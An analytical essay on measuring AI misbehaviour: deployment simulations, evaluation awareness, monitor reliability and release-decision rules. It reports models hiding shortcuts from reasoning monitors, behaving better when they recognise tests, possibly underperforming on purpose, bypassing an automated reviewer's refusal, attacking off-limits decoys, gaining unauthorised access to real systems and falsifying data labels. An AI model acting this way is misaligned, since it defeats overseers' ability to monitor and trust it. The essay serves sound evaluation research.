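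The simulation did not beat the "same rate" forecast (*p* = 0.66). It scored better on 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average. Calculator hacking accounts for most of that average gap, though the simulation would still have been slightly behind without it. Compared with the challenging prompts, the simulation scored better on six of nine behaviours (*p* = 0.047).

Those final figures came after several revisions. The researchers filed their first forecasts on March 6, before GPT-5.4's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. After looking, they found two mistakes that had favoured the simulation, one in the challenging-prompt estimates and the other a GPT-5.2 rate wrongly copied as 74 instead of 267.7.

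| Version | *p*-value against "same rate" | *p*-value against challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April 20, improved simulation, outcomes unseen | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, with both mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The only forecasts made entirely before release did not significantly beat either alternative. Williams and colleagues say the 0.047 result should not count as confirmation, because they made the last corrections after seeing the outcomes. Readers know this only because the team published each version.

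The simulation did better against the "same rate" forecast on behaviours that changed a lot. Its error was smaller for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the nine steadier ones. GPT-5.4 behaved much like GPT-5.2 in many respects, which favours a forecast of no change. A forecast that is no better on average can still be useful if it warns of large changes.

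The researchers also predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misaligned behaviour above a rate of about 1 in 35,000, and their audit of real conversations found none. That threshold assumes that the audit detects every new behaviour that appears at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations. The main evidence for this assumption is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. An audit of simulated replies would have caught it before release. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking is a single, fairly common behaviour, and the researchers tested for it in hindsight.

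### Where the errors came from

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users' conversations change after release. Williams and colleagues separated these two causes by simulating GPT-5.4 a second time, on real conversations users had with it. Any difference between this simulation and GPT-5.4's observed rates comes from the simulation, since the model and the conversations are the same. The difference between the two simulations comes from the change in conversations.

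Differences between the simulation and the live product caused most of the largest errors. If the simulation had reproduced the product perfectly, the worst error factor would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was that the simulation generated replies with different software from the live product, a mismatch they have since fixed.

Such errors can also cancel out. If the simulation halves a rate and the older conversations double it, the forecast will be right by luck. Developers should therefore report the two errors separately, even when the overall forecast is good.

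Rates also drift while a model is in use. For a typical behaviour, the researchers found more variation within a single release than between one release and the next, although the largest changes occurred between releases. Some of the drift may come from updates to the product's instructions. The researchers had sampled conversations from the whole period of the previous release, but now think the most recent ones would give better forecasts. Because of the drift, the outcome also depends on when it is measured, so for GPT-5.4 the researchers fixed the measurement period in advance, from 7 to 21 days after release.

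### Whether the model notices the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with users. To measure this evaluation awareness, Williams and colleagues collected GPT-5.2's replies from real use, simulation and several conventional tests. Separate copies of GPT-5.2 judged whether each conversation came from a test. Monitors also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being in an alignment test, or about how someone would grade or oversee it.

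| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning considers grading or oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for deception and sabotage | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| AIME, a maths competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

The simulated conversations look almost the same as real ones on all three measures, while the conventional tests were recognisable as tests mostly by their format, such as exam-style questions. The comparison leaves out the challenging prompts, which also come from real conversations. OpenAI notes that many of its own tests avoid the problem because they are drawn from real conversations. The results are therefore a good argument against artificial tests, but a weaker one against the challenging prompts that the simulation was compared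 with in the forecasts.

### Simulating agents that use tools

Replaying a conversation is harder when the model acts as an agent. A coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read files, change them or contact other services, and the original files may no longer exist. Running an unreleased model on live systems could also cause the damage the test is meant to forecast.

Williams and colleagues therefore used a second language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's staff had given to the company's coding agent, Codex. The second model could consult the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services.

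To check realism, another model saw a real and a simulated ending to the same session and had to pick the real one. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the tool simulator had none of this help and 49.5% when it had all of it, close to the 50% expected from a judge that couldn't tell them apart. But the judge was GPT-5.4, and a more capable one might notice more. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, as the judge, chose the simulated ending only 42.6% of the time for GPT-6 Astra, so some signs of simulation remained.

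### What the method misses

The method's clearest gap is rare events. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. Even that limit is optimistic, because a simulation of 200,000 replies would miss a behaviour at exactly that rate 37% of the time. Forecasts above the limit may also rest on very few replies. If the GPT-5.4 simulation contained about 200,000 replies, the extremism forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 came from only two or three. Developers still need adversarial testing for failures that are rare and severe.

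The sample also contains only what people already do. A new feature, a world event or the start of a school term can change what users ask for, and a more capable model may attract requests that users didn't send to the old one. Users also adapt, but the simulation stops after one reply, so it can't show whether a warmer answer leads a user to reveal more or whether an attacker finds a new trick. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. But that finding concerns average rates, and the forecasts could still miss harm that builds up over a long conversation.

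The researchers sampled only chats from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out Temporary Chats, business accounts, other companies' apps that run on OpenAI's models, and any conversation with an attached file. People may well save their most sensitive questions for Temporary Chats, and someone asking about a medical report is likely to attach it. The observed rates exclude the same conversations, so a close match between forecast and outcome does not show that the forecast holds for them.

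### What outsiders can do

Only the developer can run the whole procedure, because it needs recent private conversations, the unreleased model and its reasoning. The companion post *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* examines whether outside evaluators could use public conversations instead. To test this, Williams and colleagues had three GPT-5-series models reply to 100,000 WildChat conversations from 2023 and 2024.

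Forecasts based on WildChat had an average error factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for those based on recent private conversations. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Graders normally read the model's reasoning to detect misaligned behaviour, but outsiders rarely have access to it. Without the reasoning, the average error factor for those behaviours rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

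An outside evaluator could use WildChat conversations to get a rough idea of which failures are common. But WildChat's users were talking to older OpenAI models, so the method may work less well for other companies' models. Outsiders also can't check their forecasts unless the developer publishes the observed rates.

### Online experiments

In an online experiment, the developer gives a new model to a random group of users, keeps the old model for the rest, and compares the replies. Because both groups use the product at the same time, a holiday or news event affects them equally, unlike in a comparison of successive releases. Users can also react to the new model, and the product's safeguards are in place.

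The drawback of an online experiment is that any harm falls on real users. Detecting a doubling from 10 to 20 bad replies per 100,000 takes about 235,000 replies from each model. If the rate has doubled, users of the new model will receive about 47 bad replies during the experiment, 24 more than the old model would have given them. Running the simulation first, and the online experiment only if the simulation finds nothing alarming, is sensible. The group of users given the new model can start small and grow.

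An online result is hard to interpret without the size of the experiment, which OpenAI did not publish for its August test of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a developer publishes the size and also states beforehand how large an increase would stop the rollout, the model can fail the experiment.

### Forecasts in system cards

In its July 2026 card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI forecast Sol's behaviour by replaying conversations with GPT-5.5. It now simulates the old model on the same conversations too, and compares the two simulations. If the simulation underestimates every rate by half, the ratio between the two models' rates will still be right.

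OpenAI forecast that Sol would produce 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 (0.07% of replies, up from 0.05%) and about 40% fewer bad replies about mental health. The company also expected Sol to misrepresent finished work about 30% less often. OpenAI used a lenient significance threshold of 10% and did not correct for testing many behaviours, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

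The challenging prompts gave a different result for sexual content, with GPT-5.5 scoring 0.944 and Sol 0.948. Rates from real conversations after release would show which test was right, but the card was published with the model and so could not include them. OpenAI did simulate GPT-5.5 on its own conversations, and the median error factor was 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour.

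OpenAI did not use the card to check the forecasts it had published for GPT-5.5. It wrote that it could not check them fairly because it had changed the simulation too much since publishing them, and that it would prioritize such checks in future cards. Keeping a copy of the old simulation and graders would have solved the problem, though OpenAI would have had to run both versions for a while.

For coding agents, the July card does compare the forecast with the outcome, though without figures. In monitored staff use, Sol's seriously objectionable actions had increased by about as much as in the simulation. This is good evidence that the method can detect a real decline in behaviour. But some of the replayed sessions came from staff use of a near-final version of Sol, so the forecast was partly based on the same kind of work that was later monitored.

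For GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its staff's Codex tasks. Its monitor flagged severe misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's sessions and 73 of Sol's, a reduction of 53%. If the flags are treated as independent, the 95% interval for the reduction is roughly 30% to 69%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. However, the monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for credentials. At launch, OpenAI cited the overall reduction as evidence that Astra is better aligned than Sol.

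The result has other possible explanations. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated sessions, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, which came from a mix of models. When OpenAI left out every task where either model's reasoning showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer severe flags. This makes test awareness a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out awareness that the model doesn't put into words. The monitor also relies on the model's reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning is less likely than Sol's to reveal misbehaviour, so some of the drop could come from misbehaviour that the monitor missed. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a LessWrong post, argues that some of Astra's apparently better behaviour may be a warning sign. The concern has grown since then, because GPT-6.2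 Astra, released in November, shows more signs of evaluation awareness, according to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

Monitoring Astra's real sessions could help settle the question if people also check some of the sessions the monitor passed. OpenAI's account of the Astra simulation does not compare simulated sessions with real ones, or July's forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol with what happened after that release.

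## When a score stops tracking behaviour

A safety metric can become invalid after a developer adopts it, even if nobody changes the test. This happens when the model starts to recognise the test and behaves differently on it than with users. It also happens when the developer trains the model on the measure, or on something close to it, because the score can then improve even if the behaviour doesn't. In both cases the score usually looks better, so nobody has an obvious reason to question it.

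### Measuring whether a model recognises a test

The simplest method is to have a monitor search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, as Williams and colleagues did with GPT-5.2. OpenAI also tracks a broader category it calls metagaming, in which a model reasons about grading or oversight that lies outside the scenario. It warns that this reasoning may not stay visible in the text as training continues.

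Awareness rates measured this way are therefore lower bounds. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) likewise warns that models may cheat on tests more than its figures indicate. Its staff revised their monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then estimated how much cheating it still missed by running it on cases people had already found.

Testers can also ask the model whether a conversation comes from a test. The answers can differ greatly from what the model's reasoning reveals. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, an article from the policy institute IAPS, AISI found that Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time, up from 72% for its predecessor, but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions, down from 11%. A tester who counted only these disclosures would have concluded that awareness was falling. A model that calls every conversation a test would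 identify 100% of the evaluations, so testers also need to include real conversations and report how often the model calls those tests.

Developers can also look inside the model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used tools that read the model's internal activity, and a judge scored each test transcript for awareness from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal signs of awareness connect to a concrete choice the model made. Outsiders usually can't do this. Apollo Research (2026), an independent evaluator, argues that outsiders need such access because some awareness never appears in the model's written reasoning.

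None of these methods shows whether awareness changes the score. To find out, the tester has to compare behaviour in realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same task, or change the model's awareness directly. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that removing models' awareness of being tested led them to do more covert harm, and adding it led them to do less. So awareness can make a model look safer than it is, at least for some models and tests.

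### The latest figures

The highest recent rate of evaluation awareness comes from AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), which found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Anthropic's November system card gives 43% for the same model, as cheema (2026) describes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra for OpenAI before the model's September release, and Forkast reports Apollo's earlier results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

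| Model | Tester | What counted as awareness | Rate | Earlier models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2 (pre-release) | AISI | Considers that it might be in an alignment evaluation | 96% | – |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Internal signs of awareness, connected to a choice | 43% | Opus 5.5: 36%; Mythos 5.1: 35%; Opus 5: 32% |
| GPT-6 Astra, very high effort | Apollo | Reasoning states awareness | 41.1% | GPT-5.5: 27.7% |
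| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | Apollo | Reasoning states awareness | 50.6% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Apollo | Reasoning states awareness | 16% | GPT-5.5 checkpoint: 43% |

The rates in different rows aren't comparable. A model that raises the possibility that it is being tested and then dismisses it could count toward the 96%, but shouldn't count toward the 43%. GPT-5.5's rate was 27.7% in one Apollo comparison and 43% in another, so the version, the tests or the effort setting must matter a great deal. The trend within a row is more informative, and for Anthropic's models it is upward.

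OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra also shows more awareness than its predecessor but scores about the same on most alignment tests. thezvi argues that similar scores from a more aware model are a sign of losing ground. Google's newest model may show a similar pattern. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, thezvi reads Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) as showing much higher awareness than before, with mixed evidence about whether it affects the results.

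### What high awareness proves

High evaluation awareness doesn't prove that a model misbehaves outside tests. The model might notice every test and still behave the same way elsewhere, which Cheema calls evaluation invariance. In its written principles for Claude, Anthropic asks for this consistency and allows the model to point out that it may be in a test.

A clean result is weaker evidence of good behaviour when the model can recognise tests. Suppose a well-behaved model passes each test run 99% of the time and a badly behaved one passes 50%. Ten passes in a row are then about 900 times as likely from the well-behaved model. Now suppose the badly behaved model recognises 96% of the runs as tests and always passes those, while still passing half of the rest. It passes 98% of runs overall, and ten passes are only 1.1 times as likely from the well-behaved model, so they are almost no help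 in distinguishing the two.

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that thinks nothing in the scenario is real may take risks it would otherwise avoid. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra simulated cybersecurity exercises and found that it went after targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when the rules didn't mention internet access. Astra's reasoning often raised the possibility that the environment was simulated. AISI points out that if Astra attacks only when it correctly judges a target to be simulated, the result is notably weaker evidence of how it would act towards real systems.

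Models can be wrong when they believe a test is simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. A failure therefore still deserves attention even if the model believed the test was artificial.

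Capability scores have the same problem. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's biology tests, although Sequitur Research, an outside group, found large improvements on its own tests. thezvi's best guess is that the model recognised that it was being tested and was less inclined to do well. The outside tests may instead have measured different skills, and nobody has yet run an experiment to distinguish the two explanations.

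According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model in tests that followed an incident at AISI. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. The most direct way to find out would be to repeat the tests on the newer models with their awareness of being tested suppressed, as in the work Hobbhahn describes.

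### Training on the measure

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way to get credit for a task without properly doing it, such as satisfying an automated check without solving the problem. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

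A monitor that reads the reasoning counts a shortcut only if the model writes about it, so its count is the number of shortcuts multiplied by the share the model mentions. A penalty on the reasoning favours a reduction in either number. Here, some of the improvement in the visible metric came from the model mentioning a smaller share of its shortcuts.

How much the behaviour changed depends on whether the percentages are shares of all shortcuts or of all tasks. If they are shares of all shortcuts, then out of 1,000 shortcuts before the penalty, the model would have mentioned 888 and left 112 unmentioned. Afterwards, it would have mentioned about 346 and left about 198 unmentioned. Total shortcuts would have fallen by 46% instead of 61%, and unmentioned shortcuts would have risen by 77%. If the percentages are shares of all tasks, total shortcuts would have risen unless the model had previously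 mentioned taking them in more than about 41% of tasks.

The usual correction for grader error would not have caught this. On the first reading, the monitor's sensitivity fell from about 89% to 64%. A tester who kept using the old figure would have estimated 390 remaining shortcuts when there were about 544. Testers therefore need to remeasure a monitor's sensitivity after any training that could affect what it reads.

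Google now avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. It gives up an easy way to reduce bad behaviour so that the monitors stay reliable, but this may not be enough. OpenAI is fairly confident that it put no significant direct pressure on GPT-6 Astra's reasoning, yet that reasoning reveals less about misbehaviour than Sol's did. OpenAI is still looking for the cause.

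Developers can also weaken a metric without training on it, by using it to choose between versions of a model. Suppose a developer tests 20 versions on the same 1,000 prompts and releases the one with the fewest failures. If all 20 have a true failure rate of 3%, chance alone will give the best one a measured rate of about 2%. The developer would report that the failure rate had fallen by a third when it was still 3%.

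### Held-out tests

A held-out test is a test the developer never uses in training or in choosing between versions. OpenAI built several alignment tests for Astra after its training had ended. One of them begins just after an automated reviewer has refused to let the model run a command. At maximum effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs and Astra in none.

OpenAI also drew half the prompts in its jailbreak tests from an attacker model that had produced none of the training data. Reporting the two halves separately shows how far the training generalises. If a model complies with 1% of the prompts from the attacker used in training and 10% of those from the held-out one, much of the apparent improvement is specific to the attacks it trained on.

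A model may recognise a test even when the test was held out from training. OpenAI gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted decoy infrastructure that was off limits but easier to break into. At maximum effort, Sol mounted a substantial attack on the decoy in 55.4% of cases and Astra never did. OpenAI had not trained Astra on similar decoys, so memorisation probably doesn't explain its result. But OpenAI found significantly more metagaming in this test than in replayed coding work, and Astra's reasoning was largely about whether the task was deliberately impossible.

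OpenAI suggests treating tests in which models often reason about being tested like contaminated ones. Developers already disclose contamination, and Anthropic does so in more detail than OpenAI or Google, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. Reporting how often a model shows awareness of being tested beside each safety score would serve a similar purpose.

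Scores on a held-out test also become less trustworthy once a developer changes a model because of a poor result, since the test has then influenced the model. Developers should keep several test sets in reserve, record which teams have seen which results, and retire a set after acting on its results. Leaving some sets with an outside evaluator removes much of the temptation to reuse them.

### Realistic settings and independent measures

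More realistic tests give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, although Astra sometimes spotted real inaccuracies in AISI's simulations. Replayed conversations do best, since GPT-5.2 judged them to be tests about as often as it judged real conversations to be. Testers who need rare or dangerous scenarios can't rely on replay alone, and should at least measure test awareness separately for each scenario and rewrite the ones the model recognises as tests.

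Using several measures that fail for different reasons also helps. In a case like Google's, people could inspect a random sample of finished tasks and count the shortcuts in the work itself. If the monitor's count fell by 61% and the inspectors' count fell by 20%, the gap would show that the monitor was missing a growing share of the shortcuts. Two monitors that both read the reasoning would probably have produced similar counts and not revealed the problem. Person-fit statistics, which detect improbable patterns of answers, are another independent check.

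### Discounting a score

When awareness is high, the tester should state how much the score could be hiding. A simple discount assumes that the model never fails when it recognises the test, and otherwise fails as often as it would in real use:

discounted failure rate = observed failure rate / (1 − awareness rate)

If the observed failure rate is 1%, the discounted rate is about 1.8% at 43% awareness and 25% at 96% awareness. The same logic applies to the rule of three. If a model never fails in 1,000 runs but recognises 960 of them as tests, only 40 runs count, and the upper bound on its failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 7%.

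The formula also shows how much awareness it would take to explain away a good result. In a simulated research task, Apollo found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), against 36 of 100 for Sol. If Astra's underlying rate were the same as Sol's, it would have had to recognise about 99.5% of the runs as tests. Astra showed awareness in its reasoning in 41% to 51% of samples across Apollo's tests, so either it does falsify labels less often than Sol or much of its awareness goes unstated. Because awareness was high and testing lasted only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction.

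This discount is crude because it is too small if the model often recognises tests without saying so, and too large if awareness doesn't change what the model does. Measuring the effect of awareness directly is better, and cheema criticises Anthropic for offering almost no estimate of its size or direction. A developer with access to the model's internals could run the same test with and without awareness suppressed. Detecting a rise in failures from 1% to 3%, with the usual 80% power, would take about 760 runs in each condition.

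Until developers publish such experiments, comparisons between models need the discount too. If one model fails 1.7% of runs and recognises 16% of runs as tests, while its successor fails 1.0% and recognises 51%, both have a discounted failure rate of about 2%. The apparent improvement could come entirely from the newer model recognising more of the tests.

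## Combining safety and capability results into a release decision

Even after correcting its scores for grader error and discounting them for test awareness, a developer may have dozens of conflicting results. It has to use them to decide whether to release the model, release it with restrictions, or hold it back. Two developers with identical results can decide differently if they use different rules to combine them.

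### A weighted average

A weighted average makes a developer put numbers on its trade-offs, and outsiders can then dispute those numbers. The average also uses every result, and random errors in the separate scores partly cancel out.

The combined result depends heavily on which benchmarks go into it. Suppose a developer compares two models on three benchmarks of harmful requests and one of over-refusal. Higher is better on all four, so the over-refusal score is the share of harmless requests that a model answers.

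| | Three refusal benchmarks | Over-refusal benchmark | Plain average of four | Refusal and over-refusal weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.943 | 0.895 |
| Model B | 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.933 | 0.945 |

The plain average favours Model A. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that refusal benchmarks often measure nearly the same strictness, so the plain average, which includes three of them, gives strictness three-quarters of the weight. If refusal and over-refusal count equally, Model B wins easily. Model A leads only when refusal gets more than about 71% of the weight. Dropping one refusal benchmark would cut refusal's share to 67% and put Model B ahead by 0.937 to 0.927.

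Giving equal weight to the rates of harmful answers and needless refusals isn't neutral either, because it ignores how common and how serious each mistake is. Suppose that of every 10,000 requests that look dangerous, only 100 really are. Model A would answer one of the dangerous requests and refuse 1,980 harmless ones. Model B would answer eight and refuse 297. Model A is better only if one harmful answer does more damage than about 240 needless refusals. That is easy to accept for weapons but not for rude jokes, so one set of weights can't suit every subject.

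### Separate release gates

A release gate is a condition that a model must meet regardless of its other scores. A gain in coding therefore can't offset a loss in child safety. Anyone who knows the condition and the score can check whether the model passed. OpenAI added such a gate in 2026, when it made an alignment evaluation a condition for using GPT-6 Astra internally.

A release gate needs both a failure-rate limit and a rule for handling uncertainty. Suppose the limit is 3% and a model's true failure rate is 4%. If only the observed rate has to be below 3%, the model has a 40% chance of passing a 50-prompt test and about a 1% chance of passing a 2,000-prompt one, so a developer could improve its chances by testing less. If the upper end of the confidence interval has to be below 3%, no model can pass a 50-prompt test, and the developer has a reason to test more.

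Gates also don't distinguish between failure rates below the ceiling. If the ceiling is above 2.5%, a model whose failure rate rises from 0.5% to 2.5% passes, just as a model that improved would. Choosing the ceiling is also a judgement, and a developer that chooses it after seeing the results can set it just above the model's failure rate.

### No worse than the previous model

A developer can instead require that the new model be no worse than the current one, within a margin set in advance. Medical researchers use the same design, called a non-inferiority trial, when a new drug only has to match an old one. The developer calculates a confidence interval for the change in the failure rate, and the model passes if the whole interval lies below the margin. This rule doesn't require choosing an acceptable absolute failure rate, and it catches declines in safety that a fixed ceiling on the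 failure rate would miss.

This differs from finding "no statistically significant difference", which is how OpenAI defined comparable performance in its August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 Sol. On extremism, the previous model scored 0.943 and Sol 0.906, and OpenAI called them comparable. All the extremism scores in the card fit a test of 53 prompts, which would mean three failures for the previous model and five for Sol. If that is the size of the test, the 95% interval for the change runs from about 6 points better to 14 points worse, so the test could have missed a large decline.

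Under a non-inferiority rule, the model would not pass with a test that small. If both models fail 3% of prompts and the margin is two percentage points, the developer needs about 1,140 prompts per model for an 80% chance of passing.

Small declines can also add up. With a two-point margin and large enough tests, a model that loses one point at each of five releases can pass every time and end up five points worse. Comparing only with the previous model can also make a recovery look like an improvement. On gore, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.812, GPT-5.5 Instant fell to 0.604, and the May update recovered to 0.797. The May update easily passes against GPT-5.5 Instant but still scores slightly below GPT-5.3 Instant. Keeping one older model as a second comparison solves both problems.

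The margin must also fit the severity of the harm. A two-percentage-point margin is tolerable for needless refusals, but if a model gives weapons advice in 0.1% of cases, the same margin would let the rate rise to 2.1%.

### A grade against a reference model

MLCommons, an industry consortium, grades chatbots with a benchmark called AILuminate. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* explains that the benchmark compares each chatbot with a "reference model", which combines the results of the two best-performing open-weight models with fewer than 15 billion parameters.

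| Grade | Violating responses |
|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times as many as the reference |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times as many |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times as many |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times as many |
| Excellent | Below 0.1% of all responses |

The case for this approach is that buyers can understand it and the developer doesn't set the standard. In AIwire's *Shining a Light on AI Risks* (2024), Mattson of MLCommons says the aim is to produce grades that nonexperts can understand and reason with.

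But the grades are coarse. If the reference model violates the rules in 2% of responses, models at 1.1% and 2.9% both get "Good". Every grade except the top one is also relative to the reference model. If better small models bring the reference down to 1%, a model at 1.6% drops from "Good" to "Fair" even though the model itself hasn't changed. And because the scale counts only violations, a model that refused every request would be graded "Excellent".

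According to MLCommons, the current version, 1.0, covers only single exchanges, so it leaves out hazards that need a longer conversation. The grade also describes ordinary use rather than attacks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that several leading models received "Good" or "Very Good" grades, but every model tested became less safe under jailbreak attempts.

### A written argument

A developer can also write out why the model is safe enough to release, often in a document called a safety case. This is the only approach that can use evidence that has no score, such as an expert's successful attack, an incident in earlier use or the strength of a filter outside the model. For example, Sol's score on sexual content fell from 0.970 to 0.914, and OpenAI released it with an extra filter to keep graphic erotic content from users. A gate based on the model's score alone would not have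 accounted for the filter.

This flexibility is also the weakness of written arguments. The writers often work for the company that wants to release the model, and they can usually find a reason why a bad result matters less than it seems. Readers can't judge that reason without the underlying evidence. The argument is much more useful if its writers say beforehand what result would change their minds.

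### One release under five rules

Suppose a developer wants to replace its current chatbot with a new model. The new model completes 66% of coding tasks, up from 58%, and 50% of office tasks, up from 41%. On a 300-question test of dangerous biology, it scores 47%, below the threshold of 50%. The confidence interval is 41% to 53%, so the developer can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold. The developer therefore adds filters against biological misuse before doing anything else.

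The table shows the five safety metrics, corrected for grader error. All are failure rates, so lower is better. The developer set the ceilings and a margin of two points before testing.

| Failure | Trials per model | Current model | New model (95% interval) | Change in points (95% interval) | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers a harmful request | 2,000 | 3.0% | 1.5% (1.0 to 2.1) | −1.5 (−2.4 to −0.6) | 3% |
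| Refuses a harmless request | 2,000 | 6.0% | 3.5% (2.7 to 4.4) | −2.5 (−3.8 to −1.2) | 8% |
| Gives a bad reply in a long conversation about self-harm | 1,000 | 4.0% | 6.5% (5.1 to 8.2) | +2.5 (+0.5 to +4.5) | 10% |
| Approves a prohibited painkiller dose | 1,000 | 2.5% | 1.5% (0.8 to 2.5) | −1.0 (−2.2 to +0.2) | 3% |
| Gives in to a jailbreak | 200 | 8.0% | 7.0% (3.9 to 11.5) | −1.0 (−6.2 to +4.2) | 15% |

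The new model is worse on self-harm, and the difference is probably not due to chance. However, as with GPT-5.6 Sol, an online experiment shows no clear increase in bad replies. Each model replies to 2 million messages from real users, about 1,000 of which concern suicide. The current model gives five bad replies to those messages and the new one gives six.

The online experiment was too small to contradict the offline test. If the offline decline carried over in proportion, the rate in real use would rise from 0.5% to about 0.8%, and an experiment of this size would detect that rise only about one time in eight. Detecting it reliably would take about 11,000 messages about suicide per model, which means about 22 million messages of all kinds.

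| Rule | Result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of the five failure rates | Falls from 4.7% to 4.0% | Release |
| Separate gates | Every interval lies below its ceiling | Release |
| No more than two points worse | Self-harm could be 4.5 points worse, jailbreaks 4.2 | Hold back |
| Grade against a reference that answers 2.5% of harmful requests | Both models are "Good" | Release |
| Written argument | Self-harm decline is probably real; other results are the same or better | Release with restrictions |

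The average would still have favoured the new model at any self-harm rate below 10%. If the developer had also averaged in the two capability scores, the new model would have stayed ahead until more than a quarter of its self-harm conversations went wrong.

The model passes the gates because the developer set the self-harm ceiling at 10%. With a ceiling of 8%, it would have failed by 0.2 points, and a developer keen to release it would have been tempted to raise the ceiling. The reference grade covers only single harmful requests, so it doesn't reflect the self-harm problem. It also doesn't show that the rate of harmful answers halved, because both rates fall within "Good".

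Only the no-worse rule stops the release, for two reasons. The self-harm result shows an actual decline, while the jailbreak test was too small. The jailbreak result is therefore a reason to run more tests rather than retrain the model. If the models are equally resistant to jailbreaks, the developer would need about 2,700 attempts on each to have a good chance of showing it.

In the written argument, the developer has to weigh how many people the decline would affect. Suppose the product handles 100 million messages a week, about 50,000 of them about suicide. A rise in the rate of bad replies from 0.5% to 0.8% would mean about 150 more every week. The developer could keep sending conversations about self-harm to the current model while it works on a fix. If its detector caught 80% of these conversations, the extra bad replies would fall to about 30 a week. The developer should also state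 when it would reverse the decision, for example if people find more than 70 bad replies to the first 10,000 messages about suicide after release. At the old rate of 0.5%, the probability of finding that many would be well under 1%.

I would first apply gates for harms that nobody should accept in exchange for other gains, then the no-worse rule for everything else, and require a written argument for any exception.

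### What the developers' frameworks cover

Frontier developers' published frameworks mostly combine gates with written arguments, and they cover extreme harms. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI (May 2026) called that framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

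The safeguards a model needs depend on which capability threshold it reaches. At the High level, OpenAI requires strong safeguards before release, and at the Critical level it also requires them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards are sufficient. The company's leadership can accept or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision.

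Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May to meet Californian and European rules, OpenAI weighs automated test scores with other evidence, such as expert attacks, to make a "holistic judgment". If it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it may treat the model as having done so. It also records why it considers the remaining risk acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine that reasoning. The framework defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from one incident, a lower bar than in the older framework.

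Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, relies more heavily on argument. The company writes that it can't yet specify in detail which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months instead of for each release, with a separate analysis when a new model is significantly more capable than those already assessed. The report must cover the evidence, the safeguards and the remaining risk, and explain why the benefits justify that risk.

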